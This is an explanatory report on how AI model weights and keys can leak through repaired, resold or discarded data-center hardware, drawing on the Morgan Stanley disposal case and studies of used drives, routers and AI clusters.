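# How AI model weights can leave a data center on repaired, returned and retired hardware

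## Where weights and keys sit in a data center, and how hardware leaves it

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts over months on thousands of processors. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Developers guard weights against network intruders, but the weights are also stored on hardware that leaves the data center. Data centers return failed drives, memory modules and processor boards to manufacturers, sell old servers, and scrap what they can't sell. Some of these parts still hold data when they leave. The data someone could recover from a part depends on its type of memory and on what the owner did to it beforehand.

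Encrypting the weights helps, because a thief who has the drive also needs the key. But keys are stored in hardware too, so encryption alone isn't complete protection.

### The path of one set of weights

Most large models are trained on graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic that AI needs). A job on thousands of GPUs fails often, so engineers regularly save a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that normally writes a checkpoint to remote storage every 100 training steps, or about every half hour at roughly 20 seconds per step.

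A checkpoint is much bigger than the weights alone. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 14 bytes per parameter (a parameter is roughly one weight). Two of those bytes are the weight at working precision. The other twelve are a more precise master copy of the same weight and the running averages that the training algorithm needs to resume. A full checkpoint therefore contains the weights twice, and for a trillion parameters it comes to 14 TB. Engineers split a large model across many GPUs, and each GPU saves only its own piece, or shard, of the checkpoint.

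The shards may pass through several sets of drives. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes a cluster that first writes checkpoints to a 140 TB file system. The file system later copies them to cheaper bulk storage and deletes its own copy of anything nobody has used recently. It runs on virtual volumes in IBM's cloud, so the people training the model would have trouble identifying the physical drive that holds a given checkpoint. Deletion usually removes only the index entry that points to the data, and the data stay on the drive until something overwrites them. Whatever someone can still recover after deletion, erasure or loss of power is called data remanence.

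Many GPU servers also have their own drives. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, includes these local drives in its map of AI storage. A server that runs a finished model for customers may well keep a whole copy on its local drives so it can restart without pulling the model over the network again.

Weights pass from the drive into host DRAM, the main memory of the server's CPU. Checkpoints pass through the same memory on their way to storage. In the *DataStates-LLM* (2026) experiments, each server reserved 80 GB of DRAM, enough to hold about one full version of the shards from its four GPUs until they were written to shared storage. Han and colleagues also copy recent updates into the memory of the physically adjacent server, so that nothing is lost if one machine crashes. A memory module can therefore hold parts of a model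 that its own server never ran.

The weights are loaded last into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM packaged beside the accelerator, and stay there while the model runs. The Meta system trains 10 to 20 replicas of the model at once, each spread over thousands of GPUs, so the cluster contains that many complete sets of weights.

HBM and ordinary DRAM are volatile memory, which loses its contents after the power is cut. Flash chips and magnetic disks are non-volatile, meaning they retain data without power.

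### Accidental copies, and the chips that hold keys

A server can copy weights from volatile to non-volatile memory without anyone deciding to save them. When it runs short of DRAM, its operating system can move some of the contents to swap space, a reserved area of a drive. When the system crashes, it may write a crash dump, a file with some or all of what was in memory, so that engineers can look for the fault. It is hard to say how often swap space or crash dumps end up containing weights on AI servers. The buffers in *DataStates-LLM* use pinned memory, which the operating system cannot swap out, and administrators can turn swap off or keep application data out of dumps.

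Other copies end up in chips that few owners think about. Manufacturers publish a statement of volatility for each product, showing which of its memories keep data without power. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a GPU server from 2021, lists a disk-controller card with 8 GB of backup flash. If the power fails, the card copies the disk data in its cache to that flash. The host processor cannot access the flash chip, so a wiping program on the server cannot address it directly. The server's remote-management controller also has 8 GB of flash, but weights are unlikely to end up there because Dell describes the contents as firmware, drivers and diagnostics and marks the chip as closed to user programs.

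These lists need careful reading because vendors classify similar parts differently. Dell classes the battery-backed memory that holds startup settings as non-volatile. Nutanix's *Statement of Volatility* (2023), which covers servers built by Supermicro, labels similar memory volatile, but its instructions for clearing it are to remove the mains power and the battery for two minutes. Dell marks the flash chip that holds the startup code as closed to user programs, while Nutanix lists it as holding user data, and erasing it requires a programmer, a tool that writes directly to chips.

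Where an encryption key is stored affects whether it leaves the data center with the encrypted data. Dell's list places encryption keys in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in the server. A self-encrypting drive, which encrypts everything it stores, keeps its key inside the drive. Encryption software on the server normally keeps its key in DRAM while running. A key in the TPM stays in the building if a technician removes only a drive, but it leaves with the drive if the whole server goes to a reseller.

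### Four ways out

Hardware leaves a data center in four main ways:

1. The operator sends it to the vendor for repair or exchange.
2. A technician swaps the part on site and takes the old one away.
3. The operator resells the equipment or redeploys it to other work.
4. A contractor scraps it.

Failure statistics give a rough idea of how often hardware is repaired or swapped. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, and traced 78% of them to hardware. Faulty HBM was the biggest cause, at 22.9%. Solid-state drives accounted for 4.4% and the servers' main memory for 0.3%. For 100,000 GPUs, they put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day.

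Far fewer parts than that leave. *Leto* (2026) cites a set of 19 training jobs at ByteDance in which a restart on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and many of the rest presumably needed a reset or a repair on the spot. A GPU can also keep running after some memory errors by closing off the bad region. The IBM account is more relevant here because it covers who did the repairs. About 2% of IBM's servers crashed in an average month and 5% in the worst. When the board that carries the GPUs or the links between GPUs failed, the vendor fixed or replaced the system in most cases. IBM's own staff could replace memory modules.

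These figures suggest that GPU boards are the parts most likely to go back to a vendor. Their main memory holds weights only while it has power. Drives fail less often, but they can keep entire models without power.

On-site swaps are a standard feature of support contracts. Scan, a British reseller of Nvidia's DGX servers, offers next-business-day replacement parts and a visit from an engineer when a part needs changing, according to its page *NVIDIA DGX Systems Support*. It also sells customers the right to keep defective parts. Nvidia was selling that right by 2018, when its *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* gave the reason that sensitive data might remain in system memory during an upgrade or a return.

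Redeployment is easier to overlook because the part may never leave the building. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), NIST's guide to erasing storage, notes that staff swap media into other systems after a failure, and that even internal transfers need scrutiny.

What should happen before any of this is sanitization, a process that makes recovering the data infeasible for a given level of effort. It comes in three grades:

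- **Clear** overwrites or resets everything the user can address. It protects against someone with ordinary tools who reads the device through its normal interface.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, and leaves the device potentially reusable.
- **Destroy** gives the same protection and also leaves the device unable to store data again.

Those definitions follow the July 2025 draft; Chandramouli and Hibbard published the final version that September.

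Clear and purge differ partly because a drive can contain more storage than its owner can reach. The NIST draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which 900 GB is available to the user, though user data may sit anywhere in the full 1,024 GB. The hidden 124 GB could hold a sizeable piece of a large model.

Broken drives can be harder to erase. Some of the drive failures at Meta came from a firmware bug that left solid-state drives in read-only mode. The data on such a drive may still be readable, but nobody can overwrite it. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that destruction may be the only option for a failed device. An owner who shreds a drive can't return it under warranty.

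### How much of a model fits on one part

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, take up 1 TB. Spread evenly over eight accelerators, they take up 125 GB on each. They would fit in Nvidia's DGX B200 server, which has eight GPUs with 180 GB each, according to Scan. The table compares this model with parts from the Scan and Dell lists.

| Part | Capacity | What it could hold | Keeps it without power? |
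| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data drive in a DGX Station A100 | 7.68 TB | Seven full copies | Yes |
| Data drive in a DGX B200 (one of eight) | 3.84 TB | Three full copies | Yes |
| Largest memory module for Dell's server | 256 GB | A quarter of the model | No |
| HBM of one B200 GPU | 180 GB | Its one-eighth share, with room to spare | No |
| Backup flash on Dell's disk controller | 8 GB | Under 1% of the model | Yes |
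| TPM in Dell's server | 128 bytes | No usable weights, but four 256-bit keys | Yes |

A training snapshot of the same model, at 14 bytes per parameter, would need two of the 7.68 TB drives.

A single unencrypted drive can hold a full copy of the weights, which is worth the most to a thief because running it takes only computers.

A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, about 31 billion times smaller than the model. It is useful to a thief only if they have, or can get, the encrypted data it opens. If the owner used one key for many drives, it opens all of them. Without the key, a drive of properly encrypted weights is unreadable, so a tiny chip that holds the key can matter as much as a rack of storage.

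A fragment's value to a thief is harder to judge. Depending on how the engineers split the model, one GPU may hold a slice of every layer or a few complete layers, and neither will run as a working model. But servers that run the same finished model all load the same weights, so if they also split it the same way, a piece from one server fits with a piece that leaves another months later. Pieces from a training run match less well because the weights change at every step. A thief may not need every piece. Han and colleagues list CheckFree, a recovery system that handles the loss of part of a model during training by averaging instead of fetching a saved copy, with significant trade-offs. Someone with most of a model and enough computing power might try something similar, though nobody seems to have tested this on stolen fragments.

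### Who might exploit the exits

The least capable attacker is a curious buyer. According to ITPro's *Unwiped servers and drives from NCIX appear on Craigslist*, servers from the defunct Canadian computer retailer NCIX were listed on Craigslist with customer and employee data still on them, and a security consultant bought one to check. The buyer in Malwarebytes' *Hard drives containing sensitive medical data found in flea market* (2025) wasn't looking for data, but the drives came from a bankrupt Dutch software company and held records on hundreds of patients. Such buyers use ordinary tools, and properly clearing a working drive would normally stop them.

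A dishonest contractor has better access, because the owner hands over the hardware and pays for its destruction. According to an article from the IEEE Computer Society, an Idaho power company hired a firm to destroy hard drives, which then appeared on eBay. The motive in such cases is probably resale, and a contractor who knew that a drive came from an AI company could ask much more for it.

An intelligence service could do things that neither of the others can. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that a nation-state has state-of-the-art laboratory techniques for recovering data, and purge and destroy are meant to defeat those techniques. An intelligence service could also recruit someone at a repair depot, or buy used parts for years to accumulate fragments of the weights. Guo and Tomlinson name state-sponsored actors among the threats to AI data centers. A 2024 report on protecting weights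 by RAND, a US research organization, sorts 38 ways of attacking them into nine categories, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*.

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of anyone stealing an AI model's weights from a repaired, returned or discarded part. This is only limited reassurance, because copying a drive after it has left the building sets off no alarm on the owner's network, and a contractor or intelligence service would have no reason to announce the find. The publicly known leaks from such hardware involved ordinary business and medical records, and several were discovered only because a buyer looked at the drive and told someone.

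## Morgan Stanley's retired servers, 2016 to 2023

The best-documented of these leaks began in 2016, when the wealth-management arm of the US bank Morgan Stanley closed two data centers. A moving company took away the equipment and sold drives that still held customer data. Regulators investigated for years, and their orders describe who had the drives at each stage and what Morgan Stanley failed to check. The fullest account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers. Morgan Stanley settled without admitting or denying the findings.

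### From two data centers to an online auction

The moving company handled about 4,900 devices from the data centers, which were in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. Many stored no data, but the load included 53 disk arrays (shelves of drives that work together as one large disk) with about 1,000 hard drives in total. The company also took about 8,000 backup tapes.

The movers had no experience destroying data, and they weren't supposed to do it under the original plan. They had bid for the job with a disposal contractor, a company that collects, wipes, resells or destroys retired computer equipment. Under the 2014 contract, the contractor would wipe the drives or degauss them (erase them with a strong magnetic field), then resell what it could. Morgan Stanley would get 60 to 70% of the proceeds, along with a list of the devices collected, a report on what became of each, and certificates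 of destruction.

For a short time the job went roughly to plan, and the contractor logged the devices in a database that Morgan Stanley could open. Early in the project, though, the moving company stopped using the contractor and began selling the drives to another company without telling Morgan Stanley. The buyer was able to wipe drives, but the moving company never asked it to. The buyer understood that the drives had already been wiped, and it resold them. Morgan Stanley kept paying the moving company to wipe the drives, although nobody was doing it.

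The SEC order doesn't name these companies, but Morgan Stanley named them in court. According to Resource Recycling (2021), a trade publication, the firm identified the movers as Triple Crown and the buyer as AnythingIT. Morgan Stanley said AnythingIT sold the devices to a third company, KruseCom, which either destroyed them or sold them online. It also accused AnythingIT of failing to wipe the drives. AnythingIT replied that it had bought used equipment and that nobody had hired it to wipe anything. The SEC's findings a year later support AnythingIT on that point.

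On October 25, 2017, nearly a year after the job ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley. He had bought hard drives on an online auction site and had access to the firm's data on them. He wrote that a major financial institution should be following "some very stringent guidelines on how to deal with retiring hardware". Morgan Stanley eventually bought the drives back. Staub (2021) reported in *Morgan Stanley ‘ignored industry standards’ in data breach* that customers who later sued the firm alleged it had asked the consultant to overwrite the data, paid him $40,000 and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. Morgan Stanley disputed the customers' allegations.

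In June 2021 Morgan Stanley obtained 14 more drives from one of the other buyers, and a forensic analysis found at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information on 13 of them. When the SEC published its order in September 2022, the vast majority of the drives were still missing. The only evidence that the 8,000 tapes were destroyed is a January 2018 email from the company that bought the drives. The company wrote that it had sent the tapes for incineration, but that the lot number Morgan Stanley had given wasn't the one it had used.

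### The controls that would have stopped it

A chain of custody is the record of who held a device at each moment from removal to final disposal. Morgan Stanley's chain broke in several places, and an ordinary check at most of them would have prevented the loss or exposed it early.

The surest safeguard would have been to wipe the drives before they left the building, because then it wouldn't have mattered who bought them. The contract instead let drives leave with customer data on them, so the data's safety depended on what the movers did next. Overwriting a large hard drive takes hours, but staff can overwrite many at once, and a thousand drives would have been manageable for a closure planned two years ahead. Drives that no longer worked would have had to be destroyed on site.

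Morgan Stanley could also have supervised the movers and their subcontractors. It had approved the moving company to work without subcontractors, but then signed a contract that named the disposal contractor. It never vetted that contractor or its replacement. A 2013 risk assessment described the movers' services as including "local trucking, storage and long distance moving", so Morgan Stanley knew it was hiring a moving company.

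Morgan Stanley missed signs that the plan had changed. New entries stopped appearing in the contractor's database, but nobody at the firm was monitoring it. The firm apparently never asked for its share of the resale money either. A call to the contractor would have revealed that it was no longer doing the work. In March 2017 Morgan Stanley learned of problems with the movers' record-keeping, but two months later, in its annual review, it lowered their risk rating from "moderate" to "low".

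Morgan Stanley should also have noticed the problem from the paperwork. The company that bought the drives issued certificates of indemnification, which stated that it had taken possession of the devices and accepted the risk of loss, but not that anyone had wiped them. The movers forwarded these to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. The certificates carried the letterhead of a company Morgan Stanley had never approved, but Morgan Stanley didn't review them.

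Even a genuine certificate of destruction is only the contractor's claim that it destroyed the equipment. Morgan Stanley recognized this in its rules for backup tapes, which required random checks on destroyed tapes and allowed a contractor to hold tapes for at most 24 hours before destroying them. Morgan Stanley did not follow these rules for any of the roughly 40,000 tapes that the moving company handled across two projects.

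To check a certificate, the owner needs its own list of what left. Even with a list, the check can go wrong. In early 2017, Morgan Stanley hired the same movers for a smaller job, retiring 61 servers in Weehawken, New Jersey. The movers sent a certificate covering the servers, but the firm's standard required one that identified each of the 244 drives inside them. The movers sent a new version, but its serial numbers didn't match Morgan Stanley's records because each drive carried several and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives no longer existed by then, so the firm had to get information from the manufacturers to confirm that they were its own. The two companies could have avoided this by agreeing which number to record and scanning the drives together at the door.

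Morgan Stanley also had the movers clear a data center in New York City in 2016. It had no list of the devices there to compare, so it can't say how many left or what data was on them.

Six state attorneys general concluded that adequate vendor controls and hardware inventories could have prevented the losses, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023). That seems right about the vendor controls. An inventory alone couldn't have blocked the sale, but it could have shown within weeks that drives were unaccounted for. Morgan Stanley already had access to a database and received certificates but looked at neither, so a better inventory would have helped only if someone had the job of comparing it with what came back.

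### The missing branch servers

In 2019 Morgan Stanley retired about 500 small servers from its branch offices. Each kept fragments of documents that staff had recently opened, so the branch didn't have to fetch them again from a data center. In February 2020 the firm realized four were missing. The next year it took an inventory of every branch device it had ever retired and couldn't find another 38. The inventory included devices retired before 2019, so some of the 42 may have disappeared earlier.

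The servers were able to encrypt their data, but Morgan Stanley didn't turn encryption on until 2018. Even then, a flaw in the manufacturer's software meant that only newly written data was encrypted, so older data stayed readable unless it was overwritten. The firm discovered the flaw in the same month that it noticed the first four missing servers. Anyone who checked the settings in 2019 would have seen encryption switched on, and would have had to read the disk directly and look for plain text to find the problem.

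This time the firm had hired an experienced company. Arrow Electronics, which then ran a large equipment-disposal business, oversaw the project, according to *Morgan Stanley pays millions more in wake of ITAD mishaps* (Paben, 2022). ITAD is the trade's name for disposing of IT equipment. The SEC didn't say in its order who lost the servers, only that Morgan Stanley had failed to document where they ended up. Owners evidently need their own records even when they hire a competent contractor.

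Family Wealth Report wrote in January 2022 that court papers showed Morgan Stanley had later recovered the 42 missing servers. The SEC order, issued eight months after that report, still describes 42 servers as missing and is probably more reliable.

### What the failures cost

Morgan Stanley paid about $170 million in all.

| Date | Paid to | Amount | People affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2020 | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator | $60 million | No figure given |
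| August 2022 | Class-action settlement with customers, including costs | $68.2 million | Over 15 million |
| September 2022 | SEC | $35 million | About 15 million |
| November 2023 | Six states | $6.5 million | 3.37 million |

The 3.37 million figure comes from the New Jersey Attorney General's *Security Lapses Affected Personal Information Belonging to More than 755,000 NJ Residents* (2023), which gives it as a nationwide total but doesn't explain why it is lower than 15 million. ThinkAdvisor's *Morgan Stanley to Pay 6 States $6.5M Over Client Data Security* (2023) puts the number of New Yorkers at 1.1 million. Together with the more than 755,000 people in New Jersey, they would make up more than half of the 3.37 million, so that figure may be a total for the six states alone.

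The larger number counts the customers Morgan Stanley notified. It is unknown how many people's data a stranger read, and the firm has said it knows of no misuse. The firm sent the first letters in July 2020, 33 months after the consultant's email. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) states that the firm told customers about the 2016 losses because the regulator directed it to.

The customers who sued alleged that Morgan Stanley had dropped its long-standing contractor, IBM, to save about $100,000, which is roughly 1/1,700 of what the mistake cost.

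The states' settlement made many of the missing checks mandatory. Morgan Stanley must keep an inventory that records each device's serial number and location where possible, and destroy data-bearing equipment on site where it can. Its contracts must forbid disposal contractors from reselling or donating hardware that holds customers' personal information, and must extend its security requirements to subcontractors. It must also assess the risk of every disposal contractor each year, including the contractor's financial stability.

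### Drives that never reached the shredder

Morgan Stanley had planned to resell equipment, but an owner that orders its drives destroyed also has to trust whoever holds them until that happens. Two hospitals in Hokkaido, Japan, hired a local waste company to destroy old drives that held medical records and other data. The company didn't destroy them, and 33 drives reached the second-hand market, according to Xinhua's *Improper disposal of hard drives triggers massive data breach* (2026). The hospitals found out in June 2025, after someone who bought one in an online auction alerted the authorities. The drives held personal information on about 187,000 patients and staff, and as many as 510,000 people may be at risk. The hospitals' operator has filed a criminal complaint against the waste company.

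An employee can also steal drives from a disposal company that intends to destroy them properly. In 2019 a worker at another Japanese disposal firm stole 18 government drives before the firm could destroy them, and sold them on auction sites. Investigators found that the same person had sold about 3,900 storage devices over nearly four years. *Physical Destruction Isn't a Free Pass* (Connolly, 2026) gives this account. Its publisher, Blancco, sells erasure software and so has an interest in persuading owners to wipe drives before shredding them, but the advice is sound because a thief can't recover data from a properly wiped drive.

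Hiring a certified contractor may not remove the risk. In a petition update titled *Article about breach. All 3 certifiers actively investigating*, Marks (2025) alleged that a certified disposal company had spent more than a year stealing and selling thousands of computers containing sensitive data. Three certification bodies opened investigations. The allegation comes from one campaigner, but a certificate shows only that a company passed an audit, and auditors could easily miss the theft of a few drives between audits.

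### What carries over to an AI operator

Most of the custody lessons apply directly to AI operators, because they don't depend on what the drives store. Listing drives by serial number, wiping them before release and checking the certificates against the operator's own list would have caught every failure in the 2016 case. The branch servers show that an operator should also turn encryption on before the first checkpoint reaches a drive, and then confirm that it works.

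A disk array splits each file across several drives, and reading the file requires most of them, in the correct order. Morgan Stanley's policies therefore advised against moving several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. The movers left the drives in their shelves, and the company that bought them resold shelves with the drives still inside. Model checkpoints are also split into shards, so shipping a storage system's drives in separate loads would make a model harder to reassemble, but it would not protect a drive that holds a complete copy.

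Losing even one drive could therefore be serious if it holds model weights. An operator that wipes 999 drives out of 1,000 could still leak the whole model through the last one, whereas the damage from lost customer records grows roughly with the number of drives, since each one exposes more people.

An AI company might also be less likely than Morgan Stanley to learn of such a loss. The Oklahoma consultant could tell whose data he had. Someone who finds a checkpoint sees enormous files of numbers. The file names might identify the model, but a buyer who understood them could also see what the files were worth and might not report them. The SEC based its case on rules that protect customer records and information from consumer reports. Weights are neither, so those rules wouldn't require an AI company to account for lost weights.

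An AI company can also do less after a leak than Morgan Stanley and its customers could. Morgan Stanley's settlement paid for fraud monitoring, and a customer can close an account or watch for misuse. Buying back a drive doesn't remove the copies someone has made of the weights. But a model loses much of its value once better ones are available, whereas a social security number stays useful to criminals for decades.

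AI hardware is also more tempting to steal than ten-year-old disk arrays. Thieves have staged car crashes to take AI data-center equipment from trucks, according to TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the losses in the hundreds of millions. Neither report is about retired machines, but old AI servers can still sell for a high price, and a gang that hijacked a truckload for the chips would also get any unwiped drives.

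## Data found on second-hand drives, and the resale of AI clusters

Morgan Stanley learned about its missing drives because one buyer happened to look at what was on them. Researchers have been buying used equipment since 2000 to check it for leftover data. They have shown that sellers often fail to erase drives, and in some cases they have explained why. But they have mostly bought consumer devices, and there doesn't seem to be a published study of resold AI servers.

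### The MIT drives

In *Remembrance of Data Passed* (2003), MIT graduate students Garfinkel and Shelat examined 158 used hard drives, which they had bought for less than $1,000 in total on eBay and from other sellers of used hardware. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*, 129 of the drives worked, and the previous owners had properly sanitized only 12. On 28 of them, nobody had made much effort to erase anything. One of those came from a cash machine in Illinois and held a year of transactions.

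Many of the other owners had tried something that didn't work. Some had deleted their documents, which a simple undelete program could bring back. Roughly 60% of the drives had gone through a format before sale. Garfinkel (2004), in *Remembrance of Data Passed*, a set of slides on the same project, showed why that failed: formatting a 10 GB drive wrote to only about 0.1% of it. The command warned users that all data on the drive would be lost, so they had good reason to think the drive was clean. (Newer versions of Windows overwrite the whole drive in a full format, but not in a quick one.)

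By 2004 Garfinkel had 235 drives, of which 176 were readable, and he had traced some of the owners to ask what had gone wrong. One drive came from a Chicago bank's cash machine. The bank had hired a contractor to upgrade its machines, and the contractor had hired a subcontractor. The bank and the contractor both assumed that someone would wipe the drives, but the contract didn't specify how. An electronics manufacturer had a policy of clearing drives, which its staff had apparently followed by using the format command. One woman's son took her computer to a recycler, which charged $10 to recycle the drive and then sold it to Garfinkel for $5.

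Garfinkel also listed failing companies as a main source of unwiped drives, because nobody there has the job of destroying data. A biotech startup in his sample shut down and got rid of its computers without thinking about what was on them. An AI startup could easily do the same. Its weights might be its most valuable asset, but the people who understood that may have left by the time someone sells the servers.

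### Why the percentages differ so much

In 2019 Blancco, the erasure-software company, bought 159 used drives on eBay in the US, the UK, Germany and Finland with the data-recovery firm Ontrack. Ontrack searched the drives with its own recovery tools and found data of any kind on 66 of them (42%) and personal information on 25 (16%), according to the trade magazine Recycling Today. Blancco (2019) overstated this result by announcing that 42% of the drives held "sensitive data". Ontrack (2019) disclosed that the buyers had excluded drives wiped with Blancco's products. Excluding some of the properly wiped drives raises the percentage found to hold data.

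Other groups have run similar tests. The security firm NCC Group ran one for the UK's data-protection regulator, according to IT Pro's *ICO sounds alarm over second-hand hard drives*. Comparitech, a consumer technology website, commissioned another from the University of Hertfordshire. Fortune's *People Leave a Scary Amount of Data on Hard Drives* (2016) covers an earlier Blancco study. TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online* describes a test by a data-recovery company, and its *Here's why you should never sell used USB drives or SSDs* describes one by a student at Abertay University in Scotland.

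| Account | What the researchers bought | Recovery effort | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garfinkel and Shelat | 158 hard drives, from eBay and used-hardware sellers | Copied each working drive and searched the copy | 12 properly wiped | University researchers |
| IT Pro | 200 hard drives, from online auctions and trade fairs | Free forensic tools | 11% had personal data | Regulator |
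| Comparitech | 200 hard drives, half in the US and half in the UK | Forensic analysis | 59% had earlier owners' data | Consumer website |
| Fortune | 200 drives, from eBay and Craigslist in the US | Forensic team | 78% had leftover data | Erasure company |
| Blancco | 159 drives, from eBay in four countries | Proprietary recovery tools | 42% had any data, 16% personal data | Erasure and recovery companies |
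| TechRadar | 100 hard drives, bought at random | Skipped damaged and encrypted drives | Data from 35, none on 34 | Recovery company |
| TechRadar | 100 USB drives and SSDs, bought online | Publicly available tools | Files from 68, though 98 looked empty | University student |

The results range from 11% to more than 90%, probably in large part because the groups counted different things. For example, of the 129 MIT drives that worked, 117 (91%) weren't properly wiped. Lawrence Journal-World's *Discarded drives create privacy concerns* reported that 69 of them (53%) had recoverable files and 49 (38%) had significant personal information.

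For personal data alone, the regulator's 11% and Blancco's 16% are fairly close, even though only Blancco had erasure software to sell. The sponsor's interest may therefore have influenced the headline more than the count. But Blancco's results for drives varied more between 2015 and 2019 than sellers' habits could have changed in that time. It reported leftover data on 48% of drives in 2015, according to Recycling Today, then 78% in 2016 and 42% in 2019.

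The samples are also less informative than their size suggests, because drives from the same seller tend to have been treated the same way. Garfinkel bought no more than 20 drives from any one vendor, presumably for this reason, but the problem remained. In his larger sample, one eBay seller supplied eight of the 11 completely overwritten drives, and one dealer supplied 18 of the 22 cleanly formatted ones.

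None of these studies can measure what share of all retired drives still hold data. Shredded drives never reach eBay, so the most careful owners are missing from every sample.

*An Empirical Analysis of Security and Privacy Issues* (2025) tested how well low-level formatting cleans second-hand USB drives. *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices*, a 2024 survey of buyers in Switzerland, found that many format a used device without looking at its contents, and that none used forensic techniques. This may explain why so few leaks come to light. The finding is much less reassuring for model weights than for family photos, because anyone seeking weights would examine the device.

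### Keys and passwords on used routers

The closest thing to a study of used data-center equipment is about routers. In *How I (could’ve) stolen your corporate secrets for $100*, Camp (2023) describes buying 18 used corporate routers with colleagues at the security company ESET, typically for $50 to $150 each. The routers were made by Cisco, Fortinet and Juniper. One was dead, and two were a matching pair from the same network, so the team counted 16 networks. They recovered complete settings for nine of them (56%). Previous owners had properly wiped five of the other routers and protected two more with stricter settings.

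The researchers used ordinary commands and the manufacturers' own utilities. They didn't need forensic tools and never opened a case. All nine devices held enough to identify the former owner, along with either credentials for encrypted links into its network or scrambled administrator passwords that an attacker might crack. Eight of the nine held keys that routers use to prove their identity to each other.

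Routers don't store model weights, but a working password left on one could let a buyer into the network where the owner keeps its current models. The old router would then matter more than an old drive holding an outdated checkpoint. WeLiveSecurity (2023), ESET's news site, puts the average price of stolen access to a corporate network at about $2,800, many times what the routers cost. If the owner knows the router is missing, it can change the passwords and keys, a remedy it doesn't have for lost weights.

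Some owners had paid to have their routers shredded and were surprised to hear that the routers still existed. One said its router had been stolen, but never supplied a police report. Three organizations didn't respond to months of attempts to reach them. Several routers came from companies that run networks for others, and two of those companies had hundreds of clients. An AI developer that rents its computing could be in the same position as those clients, since someone else decides how to retire the equipment.

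Sixteen networks are too few to give a useful rate. Even in a random sample, nine out of 16 would be consistent with a true rate of about 30% to 80%. This sample wasn't random. The team was buying equipment for a test lab and began the study because the first router it received was full of a software company's data. It appears to have included that router in the count. Camp acknowledges that the data may not be representative. The study does establish that buyers can find live-looking keys on used network equipment without much effort, and that some of the owners are large technology companies.

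### The cluster on eBay

In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions, a hardware reseller in Minnesota, listed a whole AI cluster on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. Garfinkel had bought many of his drives on the same site.

The offer was for 300 racks with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Each rack had four compute servers and three management servers. ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) gives the details:

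- Each compute server had eight A100s with 40 GB of memory apiece, two 64-core AMD processors and 1 TB of main memory.
- Each management server had two AMD processors and 192 GB of main memory.
- The package also included racks, cooling, power supplies and Nvidia network cards.

ServerNews estimated that the GPUs, processors and memory were worth about $28 million, less than half the asking price. In *Core 4 Solutions Lists $59.7 Million Ebay Core 4 Solutions Ai Cluster*, Hunt (2026) notes that the seller's specifications match Nvidia's documentation for its DGX A100 server, but that nobody had independently checked them.

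It isn't clear whether the sale included any drives, or whether anyone had wiped them. ServerNews doesn't mention either. Hunt advises a buyer to check the serial numbers, GPU counts, memory, firmware and networking hardware, but doesn't mention storage. Neither names the previous owner, so it is also unclear what the cluster was used for and whether it ever held a model worth stealing.

It is also not known whether anyone bought the cluster. CNews' *На маркетплейсе выставлен на продажу за $60 млн суперкомпьютер для ИИ* (2026) reported that 11 people were watching the listing and that one had put the cluster in their basket. PCWPlus' *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet* reported that the listing ended on October 28 and that it was unclear whether the cluster had sold or the listing had expired.

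List (2024) reported in *Pssst… Wanna Buy An Old Supercomputer?* that the US government auctioned a complete supercomputer, Cheyenne in Wyoming, to the public in 2024. But Cheyenne was built for science, and few people would have paid much for its old files.

### How soon accelerators are resold

In July 2026, Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used GPUs, mainly Nvidia's A100 and H100. Buyers have asked for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so any H100 on that market was at most about four years old, and many were probably younger.

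That doesn't mean operators typically retire their GPUs after four years. SiliconANGLE reports that both chips remain in heavy use, and operators don't seem to publish how old their accelerators are when they dispose of them. There are only scattered signs that equipment is reaching the resale market faster. TechRadar's *Mysterious 88-core AMD CPU surfaces on eBay* describes retired parts from the largest data centers appearing online unusually quickly and in unusually large numbers, though the processors it covers appeared in small quantities.

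Prices are better evidence that old AI servers will be resold rather than scrapped. Five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price in China and sold for up to $82,000 (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). The price of the eBay cluster works out to just under $50,000 per compute server, including the management servers and everything else. High component prices are also pushing ordinary businesses toward refurbished equipment (Martins, 2026, *Can tech ever be truly circular?*).

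Resale value matters for security because an owner has a strong reason not to shred a server worth $50,000, and the server may then pass through several dealers. Nobody on a black market will keep a chain of custody. A buyer who wants the data could also pose as one of the many who only want the chips.

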